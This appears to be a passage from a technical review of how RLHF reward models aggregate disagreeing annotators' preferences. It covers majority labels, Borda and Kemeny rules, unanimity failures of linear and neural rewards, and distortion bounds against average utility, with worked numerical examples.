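### Majority-vote labels

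When several annotators judge the same pair, developers can keep all the judgements or reduce them to one label by majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects use the majority label and treat the minority's judgements as noise.

One treatment of the labels replaces every win probability above one half with 1 and every one below it with 0. By the same theorem, the reward model still ranks responses by Borda count, which is now the share of candidates that a response beats by majority, with ties counting as one half. If all candidates are equally common, this ranking matches Copeland's rule, which counts how many pairwise majorities each response wins. Xiao and colleagues propose this change to reward modelling for data with several labels per pair.

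In the running example, A wins two majority contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this method because it wins every contest. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the fitted reward follows that ranking whatever the mix of responses, because a higher-ranked response beats everything a lower-ranked one beats.

Majority labels don't solve the clone problem in general, because the mix of compared responses still affects the ranking when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so each response wins one contest and all three tie. Adding a copy of B gives A a second win and puts it first.

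Majority labels also remove the size of each majority. A response that wins 51% of judgements gets the same label as one that wins 99%. If there is a Condorcet winner, its label is 1 in every comparison, so no finite scores minimise the loss without a penalty. Only the penalty or the end of training then limits the gap between the winner's score and that of a response it narrowly beat.

Xiao and colleagues give a separate reason to see this as a drawback. If three of five annotators prefer one response and two prefer the other, they suggest that a language model should give the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. Turning BTL rewards into probabilities in the usual way reproduces these shares if each annotator's label is kept. With majority labels and no penalty, the model always gives the first response.

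Xiao and colleagues argue in the same paper that standard training often respects majorities already, with no change to the loss. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If every pair has exactly one label, all the observed win shares are 0 or 1, and the standard fit follows Copeland's rule, which puts the Condorcet winner first if there is one and reproduces the majority ranking if the majorities are consistent. They suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice, but call the agreement largely incidental because it comes from the cost of labelling.

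The majorities in this result come from the collected labels, and with one label per pair, one person's choice decides the majority. Suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs in the running example. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. C wins both 4% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24% of the time. So A, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first in the data only as often as B. Over many repetitions, A would average 1.2 wins and B would average 1.3, which is the Borda order again.

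The result also assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses. Procaccia and colleagues note that newly generated responses may each appear in only one comparison. With an unrestricted reward, such data establish only that each chosen response scores higher than the one it was paired with, so any ranking across pairs must come from how the reward model generalises. This weakens the explanation for RLHF's success, even if the theorem is correct.

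The treatment of labels also helps to explain a conflicting description in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training on a reward model to finding a Copeland winner, not a Borda winner. Every pair in its example is either unanimous or tied, so taking a majority vote doesn't change the win probabilities, and the Copeland and Borda rules agree. They can disagree when the data contain majorities of different sizes.

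### Other loss functions

Developers can also keep every judgement and change the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, look for losses that correspond to other voting rules. One of them, which they call Soft Kemeny, is

loss = σ(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / τ)

where τ is a positive number. It approximates Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements.

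Take a pair in which a beats b in a share p of judgements, and write Δ for r(a) − r(b). The average loss on the pair is

p × σ(−Δ/τ) + (1 − p) × σ(Δ/τ)

As τ approaches zero, σ(Δ/τ) approaches 1 if a has the higher score and 0 if b does. The average loss therefore approaches the share of judgements that the ranking contradicts, which is 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. Adding up these shares over all pairs gives Kemeny's criterion.

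In the running example, the order A, B, C contradicts 40% of the judgements between A and B, 40% of those between A and C, and 10% of those between B and C, for a total of 0.9. The Borda order B, A, C has a total of 1.1 because it contradicts 60% of the judgements between A and B. The other four orders have totals from 1.3 to 2.1. Soft Kemeny puts A first when τ is small enough, because A, B, C has the lowest total.

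The BTL loss on a contradicted judgement grows without limit as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so the best scores have to fit the sizes of the majorities. B's 90% majority against C therefore helps to put B above A. The Soft Kemeny loss on a judgement is never more than 1, and once B is well above C, widening the gap barely reduces the loss. B's strong result against C then doesn't affect whether A or B should come first.

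This makes training harder because the gradient from a judgement is largest when the two scores are equal and shrinks as they move apart in either direction. A pair misordered by 5τ gets less than 3% of the maximum gradient, whereas under the BTL loss badly misordered pairs get the largest gradients.

If all the scores begin equal, the first step of gradient descent also puts them in Borda order, because it moves each in proportion to BC(a) − 0.5, as it does under the BTL loss. In the running example with τ = 1 and small steps, B leads at first, and A begins to catch up only when B is about 1.3 points above C. A developer who stopped training early, or used a strong penalty on the scores, could therefore still get the Borda order from Soft Kemeny. An and colleagues prove their result for the scores that minimise the loss and make no claims about how training reaches them.

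The experiments compared the losses on synthetic data with five, seven or nine responses, each with its own free score, and didn't include a language model. Soft Kemeny came consistently closer to the Kemeny ranking than the BTL loss did. When the data mixed several hidden contexts, soft Kemeny always put the Condorcet winner first, which the BTL loss often failed to do. The BTL loss also did badly on data where responses had consistent utilities, which is harder to explain. If each win probability rises with the difference between two utilities, the Borda and Kemeny orders are the same, so the errors would have to come from sampling or optimisation.

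An and colleagues propose another loss for Copeland's rule, but their proof doesn't establish the connection. It counts how many responses each response outscores under a reward that has already been learned, and this count would reproduce the order of any reward. It doesn't show that minimising the loss ranks responses by the majorities they win among annotators. When the loss is close to its limit and its penalty is small, the average loss on a pair is twice the share of contradicted judgements minus 1, so minimising it gives Kemeny's ranking again. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules agree on first place whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but can disagree when there isn't.

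Matching other losses to voting rules can also be imprecise. The same paper classifies the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − (r(chosen) − r(rejected))), as Borda-like. In the running example, this loss is lowest when A and B have the same score and C is 1 point below them, although B has a higher Borda count than A.

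## Does the Borda result hold for reward models that must generalise?

The theorem assumes a fixed list of responses to one prompt, with unlimited comparisons of every pair and a separate score for each response. Real datasets often contain only one or a few comparisons per prompt, so annotators never judge most pairs. Developers also train one set of parameters to score every response to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a model must generalise from the judged responses to new ones, from the prompts in the dataset to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population.

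Too few comparisons make the scores noisy, but shared parameters can change the order of the scores even with unlimited data. They can also make the reward model violate unanimity, the requirement that a response should score higher than another if every annotator prefers it. The Borda count always meets this requirement when annotators have consistent rankings, so a reward model that violates it does not follow the Borda order.

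### Rewards that are linear in fixed features

In the simplest model with shared parameters, a list of numbers called features describes each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(a) = θ₁ × x₁(a) + θ₂ × x₂(a) + …

Developers get a model like this if they freeze a pretrained language model, use its embedding of a response as the features, and train only the weights θ.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that fitting such a reward can violate unanimity. They consider methods that choose the weights to minimise

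the sum over all pairs of n(a,b) × ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

where n(a,b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b and ℓ is a loss function. For the BTL loss, ℓ(x) = log(1 + exp(x)). The result holds for every loss that meets two conditions:

- ℓ falls below ℓ(0) for some x, so that giving all responses the same score isn't automatically optimal
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex

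The hinge loss and the exponential loss also meet the theorem's conditions. In the theorem, each annotator has their own linear reward and ranks all the responses, and every pair counts equally. Missing data therefore can't explain the failure, and neither can annotators whose preferences are too complicated for the model. The proof shows that for each such loss, unanimity fails for some set of responses and annotators, but it doesn't show how common such sets are.

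The paper's example uses six responses, three originals and a near-copy of each, but four responses are enough to show the problem. The weights printed for one annotator type don't produce the ranking assigned to it, but other weights do, so the proof is still valid.

Let the two features be length and accuracy. Suppose that 80% of annotators give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2, and the other 20% give length −2 and accuracy 1. Both groups value accuracy but disagree about length. The first group ranks the responses below in the order P, Q, R, S, and the second in the order S, Q, R, P, so all annotators prefer Q to R.

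| Response | Length | Accuracy | Borda count | Unrestricted score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.725 | 2.33 | 2.13 |
| Q | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.625 | 1.79 | 1.22 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show the scores that minimise the BTL loss given unlimited data, with S set to 0. The unrestricted scores follow the Borda order, but the linear reward ranks R above Q. Its weights are about 0.86 for length and 0.40 for accuracy, so R's slightly greater length outweighs Q's slightly greater accuracy.

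A linear reward could have produced the Borda order, P, Q, R, S. The first group's own weights, 1 and 2, give this order, which also agrees with the majority on every pair. The BTL loss leads to different weights because it also depends on the sizes of the gaps in reward. P beats Q and R in 80% of judgements, but it is no more accurate than either, so only a high weight on length, where P exceeds both, can account for those wins. That weight also makes the model overestimate how often P beats S, predicting 89% when the true figure is 80%, and a higher weight on accuracy would widen the error. The unanimous preference for Q over R favours accuracy, but Q and R are so similar that raising the accuracy weight by 0.1 changes the gap between them by only 0.01 points.

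The failure can happen even if annotators aren't unanimous. If a few of them preferred R to Q, the data would support Q less strongly, and R would be even further ahead under the linear reward.

### What remains of the theorem

The theorem rests on one equation for each response, which sets its predicted average win probability equal to its Borda count. A linear reward has only one equation for each feature k:

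the sum over a of D(a) × x_k(a) × (predicted average for a − BC(a)) = 0

In the example, this gives two equations for four responses. The model can satisfy both while predicting average win probabilities of 51% for Q and 52% for R, although their Borda counts are 62.5% and 37.5%. With a suitable third feature, the weights could produce any set of gaps between the four scores, so the model would again rank the responses by Borda count.

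The equation is easiest to interpret for a feature that is either present or absent, such as an apology. Taken together, the responses that contain an apology win exactly as often as the model predicts, but its predictions for individual responses may be wrong. Under the theorem, by contrast, the predicted total is right for each response.

A similar equation holds for a neural network if training reaches a point where all the derivatives are zero and there is no penalty on the parameters. This equation replaces x_k(a) with the rate at which the score of a changes with parameter k, and it sums over all prompts. How closely the network follows the Borda order depends on how freely its parameters can change one score without changing the others.

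### Disagreement as a limit on the size of the weights

If all annotators in the example had belonged to the first group, the weights 1 and 2 could have grown without limit while keeping the same ratio, as the scores of an unrestricted reward can when everyone agrees. The 20% who disagree prevent this, because the loss on their judgements increases as the score gaps they dispute widen.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this effect to a finite budget and shows that an explicit limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure with just one annotator. Suppose she gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). She ranks the first response highest, then the third, then the second. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the BTL loss is lowest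 at weights of about 0.998 and 0.055, which put the third response last. Nearly all the budget goes to the first feature because it separates the first response from the other two. The third response differs so little from the second that ranking this pair correctly would barely reduce the loss.

Weight decay also keeps parameters small, so it might have a similar effect in practice.

### More flexible rewards

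A linear reward on frozen features is a crude model of a modern reward model, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that two larger classes of function don't solve the problem either. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Many people will rarely agree unanimously, but one response can easily be better than another on each of three principles.

The first result concerns polynomials of any fixed degree d. If the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, there is a set of d(d + 1) + 2 responses for which the best polynomial violates unanimity. That is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Two features and three voters are enough, and the voters agree on only one pair of responses.

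The proof starts with both responses in this pair at the same point. It places the other responses so that a linear function gives all of them exactly the scores that an unrestricted fit would, and no other polynomial of degree d or less does. It then moves the two responses slightly apart, in a direction that every voter prefers but along which the linear function decreases. This small move barely changes the best-fitting polynomial, so that polynomial also decreases in this direction and ranks the pair opposite to every voter's preference.

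The second result covers neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, ReLU activation and suitably bounded parameters. The number of responses in the construction grows roughly with the cube of the width.

In both results, the reward function is fixed first and the responses are then chosen to make it fail. For a given finite list of responses with different features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one any score, so the Borda theorem applies again. Adding parameters helps with any particular finite list, but a language model can write practically unlimited responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but they haven't proved it. The constructions also require the responses to be placed very precisely and keep the features frozen, whereas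 developers often train the embedding together with the final layer. The results show that a larger model doesn't guarantee the Borda result, but they don't show how often real reward models fail.

### Ways to restore unanimity

Training on majority labels is only a partial remedy. Ge and colleagues prove that it recovers the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce that ranking, for any nondecreasing loss that meets the first of their two conditions. But they prove that every linear method that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some data. Sometimes no linear reward can reproduce all the majorities, so the method has to reverse at least one. It may reverse a unanimous one, because majority labels don't distinguish unanimous preferences from narrow majorities.

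Ge and colleagues propose a method that considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The result satisfies unanimity and matches the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. The number of linear programs to solve grows with the square of the number of responses, which is manageable for a short list but very different from training on a large dataset by gradient descent. The guarantees cover only the responses on the list.

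*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another algorithm for linear rewards. On synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm violated unanimity and the majority ranking less often than a linear BTL fit did. It is still an open question how to run it efficiently on many responses and how to extend it to non-linear rewards.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of training and change the data. For a linear reward, a comparison of a with b matters only through the difference between their features. They prove that unanimity holds if these differences point in all directions equally often and all have the same length, provided at least two voters have different directions. The guarantee applies to a broad class of convex losses, including the BTL loss, and covers pairs that nobody has compared.

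This is because, under these conditions, the loss on each voter's judgements depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that voter's weights, when the overall size of the fitted weights is held fixed. If the fitted weights violated a unanimous preference, rotating them closer to every voter's weights at once would reduce the total loss. The fitted weights must therefore lie among the voters' weights.

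Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example with P, Q, R and S, this alone puts Q above R, because the small difference between Q and R then counts as much as the large ones. Making the directions even is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that making the directions even isn't enough if the lengths vary.

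Their ideal data still don't guarantee the majority ranking. They question whether that ranking is desirable here, since with two types of voter the reward would switch completely from one type's weights to the other's as soon as the second type exceeded half the population. The ideal data also don't guarantee the Borda order for a particular list of responses.

### Tests of the Borda prediction

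These proofs show that the Borda order can fail, so experiments are needed to find out how well trained reward models follow it. In the simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, with responses between 0 and 1 and a coin flip that affects the utility of those from 0.8 up, the learned scores followed the Borda count. This is clear evidence that the scores were not tracking average utility, because the response at 1 has the highest average utility but a Borda count of only 0.55, the same as the response at 0.45.

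The simulation is less useful for distinguishing the Borda count from other voting rules. Copeland's rule, for example, scores a response by the share of responses it beats by majority, with ties counted as one half. For a below 0.8, response a scores a + 0.1 under both rules. From 0.8 up, the Borda count rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and the Copeland score from 0.40 to 0.60. Copeland's rule would therefore produce a very similar curve, and the paper shows the agreement with the Borda count only as a plot, without a numerical measure that might distinguish the two.

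Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained language-model reward models on mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They use the theorem to interpret the results, but they don't compare the fitted scores with Borda counts.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared BTL fits with raw win counts in a simulation. They gave each of 100 items a true value, simulated noisy comparisons, and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true values. With about 550 comparisons of random pairs, BTL scores correlated better with the true values than win counts did. Each item appeared in only about 11 comparisons, so some faced stronger opponents than others by chance, and only the BTL fit corrects for this.

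When the simulation covered all 4,950 pairs, win counts reached a correlation of about 0.96. The BTL fit needed around 20,000 random comparisons to match them. So the two methods can give different results when data is sparse, even if developers choose pairs at random.

This simulation has no bearing on how a reward model settles disagreement, because all the judgements come from one set of true values. It measures how well each method recovers those values, not how closely the two methods agree. The items also have no text or other features from which a model could generalise.

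None of these experiments compares the scores of a language-model reward model with Borda counts from a known mixture of annotators. Such a test would need prompts for which annotators of each type had compared every pair of responses, and for which the Borda order differed from both the majority ranking and the order of average utility. Researchers could train the reward model on a small share of these comparisons and see which of the three orders its scores followed on held-out prompts. Repeating this with larger models and more comparisons per prompt would show whether the scores move towards the Borda order as the theorem's conditions are more closely met.

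## How far can the Borda order depart from average utility?

Even a reward model that follows the Borda order perfectly can rank responses in a different order from their average utilities. The two orders match if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response's utility. Otherwise, the response with the highest Borda count can have a much lower average utility than another response.

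### When the two orders agree

Split the utility of each response into its average and a deviation ε(a) that depends on the hidden context and averages zero:

u(a,z) = U(a) + ε(a)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking by Borda count and ranking by average utility give the same order under two conditions:

- the deviations of different responses are independent and have the same distribution
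- the difference between two deviations has some chance of falling arbitrarily close to zero

The second condition adds little, because two independent draws from the same distribution always have some chance of landing close together.

To see why the orders agree, suppose U(a) is higher than U(b). Against any third response c, the deviations help a and b equally often, and a starts from a higher average, so a wins at least as often as b. Against each other, a and b would each win half the time if their averages were equal, so a's higher average gives it more than half the wins. This means a ranks above b in the Borda order for any mix of candidates.

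The assumption is plausible when most disagreement comes from slips of attention or small errors of judgement, and when the responses are about equally hard to judge. It can also hold despite some differences between people. For example, if a generous annotator values every response 2 points more than others do, the extra points cancel in each comparison.

It is less plausible when some responses divide people more than others. Suppose the deviations are independent and normal, and three responses are equally common:

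- a has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 10
- b has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1
- c has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1

Response a beats b in 52% of judgements and c in 54%, while b beats c almost every time. The Borda counts are therefore about 0.52 for a and 0.66 for b, so b ranks above a even though a has the higher average utility. A careful but bland answer to a political question might outrank a more divisive one in this way.

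### The utilities behind the running example

The running example has the same structure. These are the utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues attach to it:

| Response | 60% of annotators | 30% | 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.567 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.600 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.333 |

The average utilities rank the responses A, B, C, and a majority agrees with this order on every pair, but Borda count puts B first. A rule that followed the majority would have matched average utility here, unlike in the Pell Grant example, where the majority disagreed with average utility.

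B comes first because 90% of annotators prefer it to C, although each of them values B only 1 point more than C. A beats C in only 60% of judgements, but each annotator who prefers A values it 8 points more than C.

This also affects the trained policy. If the starting model gives each response a third of the time, its average utility is 3.6. Training on the fitted reward with a KL weight of β = 1 raises this to about 3.96, because the policy gives C less often. With β = 0.1, the policy gives B 81% of the time and average utility falls to about 3.4, below its starting value. As β approaches zero, average utility falls to 2.8.

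### Why strong preferences count for less

If annotators could report utilities on a common scale, developers could fit the reward to them by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this would recover each response's average utility, because the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from the data. Fitting the reward to comparisons produces a different average.

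For a fixed context z, let F_z(x) be the share of candidate responses worth less than x, plus half the share worth exactly x. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that

BC(a) = the average over z of F_z(u(a,z))

This is because F_z(u(a,z)) is the average result of comparing a with a random candidate in context z. Averaging it over all contexts gives the average win probability, which is the Borda count.

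In the running example, A is the best of three responses for 60% of annotators. It beats the other two and ties with itself, so F_z is (2 + 1/2)/3 = 5/6. For the other 40%, A is the worst and F_z is 1/6. A's Borda count is the average over annotators, 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.567.

Average utility is the mean of u(a,z), so it differs from the Borda count only in not applying F_z. F_z converts each utility to a percentile, which removes information about how far ahead A is.

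With many responses, extreme utilities also count for less if an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve. If the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an improvement from 0 to 1 raises F_z by 0.34, but an improvement from 2 to 3 raises it by only 0.02. The same gain counts about 16 times as much in the middle of the range as near the top. A response that is slightly above average for everyone can therefore overtake one that is outstanding for some people and poor for others.

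The Borda order matches the order by average utility if every annotator's utilities cover the same range evenly, because F_z is then a straight line. If the ranges differ, the Borda count rescales them to match, so an annotator whose utilities run from 0 to 1 has as much influence as one whose utilities run from 0 to 100.

### Why comparisons cannot identify average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, including a different loss or voting rule, can always recover average utility from comparisons that don't record who made them, even with unlimited data.

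Their proof uses two responses. Response a is worth 0 to everybody, and the value of b depends on which of two worlds the data come from:

| | Value of b to half the annotators | Value of b to the other half | Average utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second world | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both worlds, half the annotators prefer b and half prefer a. A method that uses only the comparisons has the same data in both worlds, so it must give the same scores. Those scores are wrong in the second world if they rank b above a, and wrong in the first if they rank a above b or are equal.

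The running example has the same ambiguity. If the 60% of annotators who prefer A valued it at 4 instead of 10, they would still rank the responses A, B, C. But A's average utility would fall to 2.4, and B would lead on both average utility and Borda count. A leads on average utility only if those annotators value it above about 4.67, and their comparisons don't show whether they do.

The proof assumes that each annotator always picks the response with the higher utility. People tend to make more mistakes when two responses are almost equally good to them, so how often they make mistakes gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Halpern and colleagues explain that this information is not enough to identify average utility unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility.

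For example, suppose each annotator chooses according to their own BTL model. For 20% of them, b is worth 10 more than a, and they almost always choose it. For the other 80%, b is worth 0.51 less, and they choose it 37.5% of the time. Altogether, b wins half the comparisons, and its average utility is about 1.6 higher than a's. If instead the 20% strongly prefer a and the 80% slightly prefer b, with the same utility gaps, the comparisons still split evenly, but a has the higher average utility.

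If the probability of preferring one response to another were a linear function of the difference in utility, the Borda order would match the order of average utility, because the average win probability would depend only on the average difference in utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences, so comparisons between responses of similar value come closer to identifying average utility. How far the Borda order can depart from average utility therefore depends on how much the curve bends over the range of people's utilities.

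### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method obtains. A distortion of 2 means the method always obtains at least half of the best achievable average utility.

Without random mistakes, the Borda rule's distortion has no limit. In the running example, dividing everyone's utilities for B and C by 1,000 wouldn't change any ranking, so B would still come first, with an average utility of 0.0028 compared with 6 for A. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that no deterministic rule has bounded distortion without assumptions about utilities. The usual assumptions about the scale of utilities help, but the bounds then grow with the number of candidates, which is practically unlimited for a language model.

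Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator prefers a to b with probability

σ(η × (u(a) − u(b)))

where u is that annotator's own utility. The number η measures how sharply annotators distinguish responses, and it is the same for everyone. With a small η, their choices are almost random. With a large one, they nearly always choose the response they value more.

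The bounds depend on the quantity

K = (η/4) / (σ(η) − 1/2)

The numerator is the slope of the choice curve at zero, where it is steepest, and the denominator is its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1. K is close to 1 when η is small, because the curve is then nearly straight, and close to η/2 when η is large. With unlimited data, Gölz and colleagues prove that

- the distortion of the Borda winner is at most K², or about η²/4 for large η
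- its distortion is at least about η for large η
- no method can guarantee a distortion below K when there are many responses and each annotator judges only one pair

Methods that optimise pairwise preferences directly can achieve K. The table shows the bounds for different levels of sharpness, described by how often an annotator would prefer a response worth 0 to one worth 1:

| Frequency of this mistake | η | Best possible guarantee, K | Upper bound for the Borda winner, K² |
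|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

At a mistake rate of 1%, the Borda winner has at least 18% of the highest average utility, while the best method can guarantee about 43%.

The upper bound follows from two straight lines that enclose the choice curve. Write S for the steepest slope, η/4, and s for the average slope, σ(η) − 1/2. For any two responses a and b,

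s × U(a) − S × U(b) ≤ p(a,b) − 1/2 ≤ S × U(a) − s × U(b)

Let b be the Borda winner, a the response with the highest average utility, and U(D) the average utility of a random candidate. Averaging these inequalities over all opponents gives

BC(b) − 1/2 ≤ S × U(b) − s × U(D)

BC(a) − 1/2 ≥ s × U(a) − S × U(D)

The Borda winner has a count of at least one half, since that is the average count of all candidates. The upper inequality therefore implies that U(D) is at most K × U(b). Because BC(b) is at least as high as BC(a), combining the two inequalities also gives

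U(a) ≤ K × U(b) + (K − 1) × U(D)

Replacing U(D) with its maximum, K × U(b), shows that U(a) is at most K² × U(b).

The limit on all methods comes from a population that splits evenly on every pair of responses. Suppose η = 4.6 and 2.3% of annotators value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel out, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special response, even though its average utility is about 2.3 times that of the others. A method can only guess which response is best, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong.

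The Borda winner can do worse than this. Take η = 10, where K is 5, and an invented population:

| Share of annotators | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 98.1% | 0 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.016 | 0.0021 | 0.010 |

If c makes up 98% of the candidates and a and b 1% each, then b has the highest Borda count, although a's average utility is almost 8 times b's. An annotator in the top row is nearly as certain to choose c over a as c over b, so a's utility of 0.7 for them adds little to its Borda count.

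Such cases are fragile. All three Borda counts are within 0.0002 of one half, so telling them apart would take tens of millions of judgements. Nearly everyone is also almost indifferent between the responses. The bounds describe the worst case and are a poor guide to the typical loss.

Moderate noise can bring the Borda order closer to average utility. If the utilities in the running example are divided by 10, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and annotators choose with η = 4.6, A beats B in 68% of judgements and C in 70%. B beats C in only 59%, because most annotators see little difference between them. A now has the highest Borda count. B overtakes it only when η exceeds about 22.5, where an annotator choosing between options whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the higher one about 90% of the time. However, with more noise, developers need more comparisons to estimate the win probabilities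 accurately enough.

The bounds also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous language models, asks which is better, and ranks the models with a BTL fit. According to Gölz and colleagues, if the pairs were drawn independently, the leading model could have an average utility about η times lower than another model's. They are more concerned about how the site chooses pairs, since it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

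### When the policy must stay close to the starting model

The K² bound applies to a policy that always gives the Borda winner. Developers usually keep the policy close to the starting model, so Gölz and colleagues also consider policies whose KL divergence from that model stays below a fixed limit. They compare the trained policy with the best one within the same limit. (They show that the usual KL penalty leads to the same policies as a suitable limit.)

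Distortion can then grow exponentially with η. The following numbers adapt their construction to η = 10:

| Share of annotators | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Suppose that nearly all responses in the comparison data are c, and a and b together make up one in 10,000. Both almost always lose to c, but b wins 0.10% of its comparisons with c, because a few annotators love it, while a wins 0.06%. Annotators hardly ever compare a with b, so the fitted reward ranks b above a even though a beats b in 73% of judgements.

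Without a KL limit, this mistake wouldn't matter, because c has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model gives a and b about half the time each, and c so rarely that no policy within the KL limit can make it common. A limit of log 2 is just large enough for the policy to go from an even split to always giving a or always giving b. Training moves the policy to b, which has an average utility of 0.001, while a has 0.1. The loss is a factor of about 100, compared with a maximum of 25 for the unrestricted Borda winner. Making the small group even smaller can raise the factor above 600.

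This result relies on a large mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model writes. In the standard set-up, both come from the same model. Gölz and colleagues know that the distortion can still reach about η in that case, but they leave open how bad it can be. A mismatch is likely if developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers, but it would rarely be as extreme as in the example.

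In their most negative result, Gölz and colleagues construct cases, for any η above zero, where the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit because the pairs are not independent draws. The BTL loss is no longer linked to the Borda count on such data, so the result shows a failure of the BTL fit, not of the Borda rule.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) responds to the exponential result and shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. It changes the question by studying RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range, and by focusing on the mismatch between the training data and the starting model's outputs.

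The example above shows why clipping can help. The fitted rewards of a and b are about 7.4 and 6.9 points below that of c. If a developer raised all lower rewards to 5 points below the highest, a and b would have the same reward. Training would then not favor b over a, and the policy would continue to give each about half the time. Its average utility would be about 0.05, which is half of the best achievable value instead of a hundredth of it.

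The two papers are compatible, because the exponential result concerns unclipped rewards and allows any mismatch. They differ mainly on which assumptions describe practice. The exponential bound is a poor guide to the likely loss for a developer who clips rewards and collects comparisons from the model being trained. But it is still a reason to be cautious about fitting an unclipped reward to one model's answers and using it to train a very different model.

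### Comparing utilities between people

All these results treat average utility as the standard, which assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's. But people's preferences don't provide a common unit for their utilities. If someone always chooses the option with the higher expected utility, multiplying all their utilities by 10 changes none of their choices, even between gambles.

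Rescaling some annotators' utilities can change the averages without changing anyone's ranking. In the running example, multiplying by 10 the utilities of the 40% of annotators who rank A last gives averages of 6 for A, 11.8 for B and 9.2 for C, so B comes first. Whether the Borda order departs from average utility in this example therefore depends on how the annotators' utilities are scaled relative to each other.

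A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives some support to adding utilities. It assumes that each person, and society, has consistent preferences over gambles, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing equal ones requires a way to compare people's scales. The theorem also concerns utilities that describe choices between gambles, whereas annotators only compare responses.

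One way to choose the scales is to give every annotator's best response a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0. In the running example, the averages are then 0.6 for A, 0.425 for B and 0.3 for C, so A comes first. This scaling gives everyone a similar say, but someone who hardly cares about the choice counts as much as someone whose education depends on it. The Borda count has the same drawback because it replaces utilities with percentiles.

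Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so some people can care less than others. They use the same η for everyone, which means that a given difference in utility makes everybody's choices equally consistent. This gives different people's utilities a common unit. In practice, it also treats consistency as a measure of how much people care. An annotator who reads quickly and makes many mistakes appears to have weak preferences, while someone with firm opinions about punctuation appears to have a great deal at stake.

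Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Adding 10 to every utility in the running example leaves all comparisons and differences between averages unchanged, but the ratio between A and B falls from 2.14 to 1.25. A distortion of 2 therefore has a clear meaning only if zero utility has a clear meaning.

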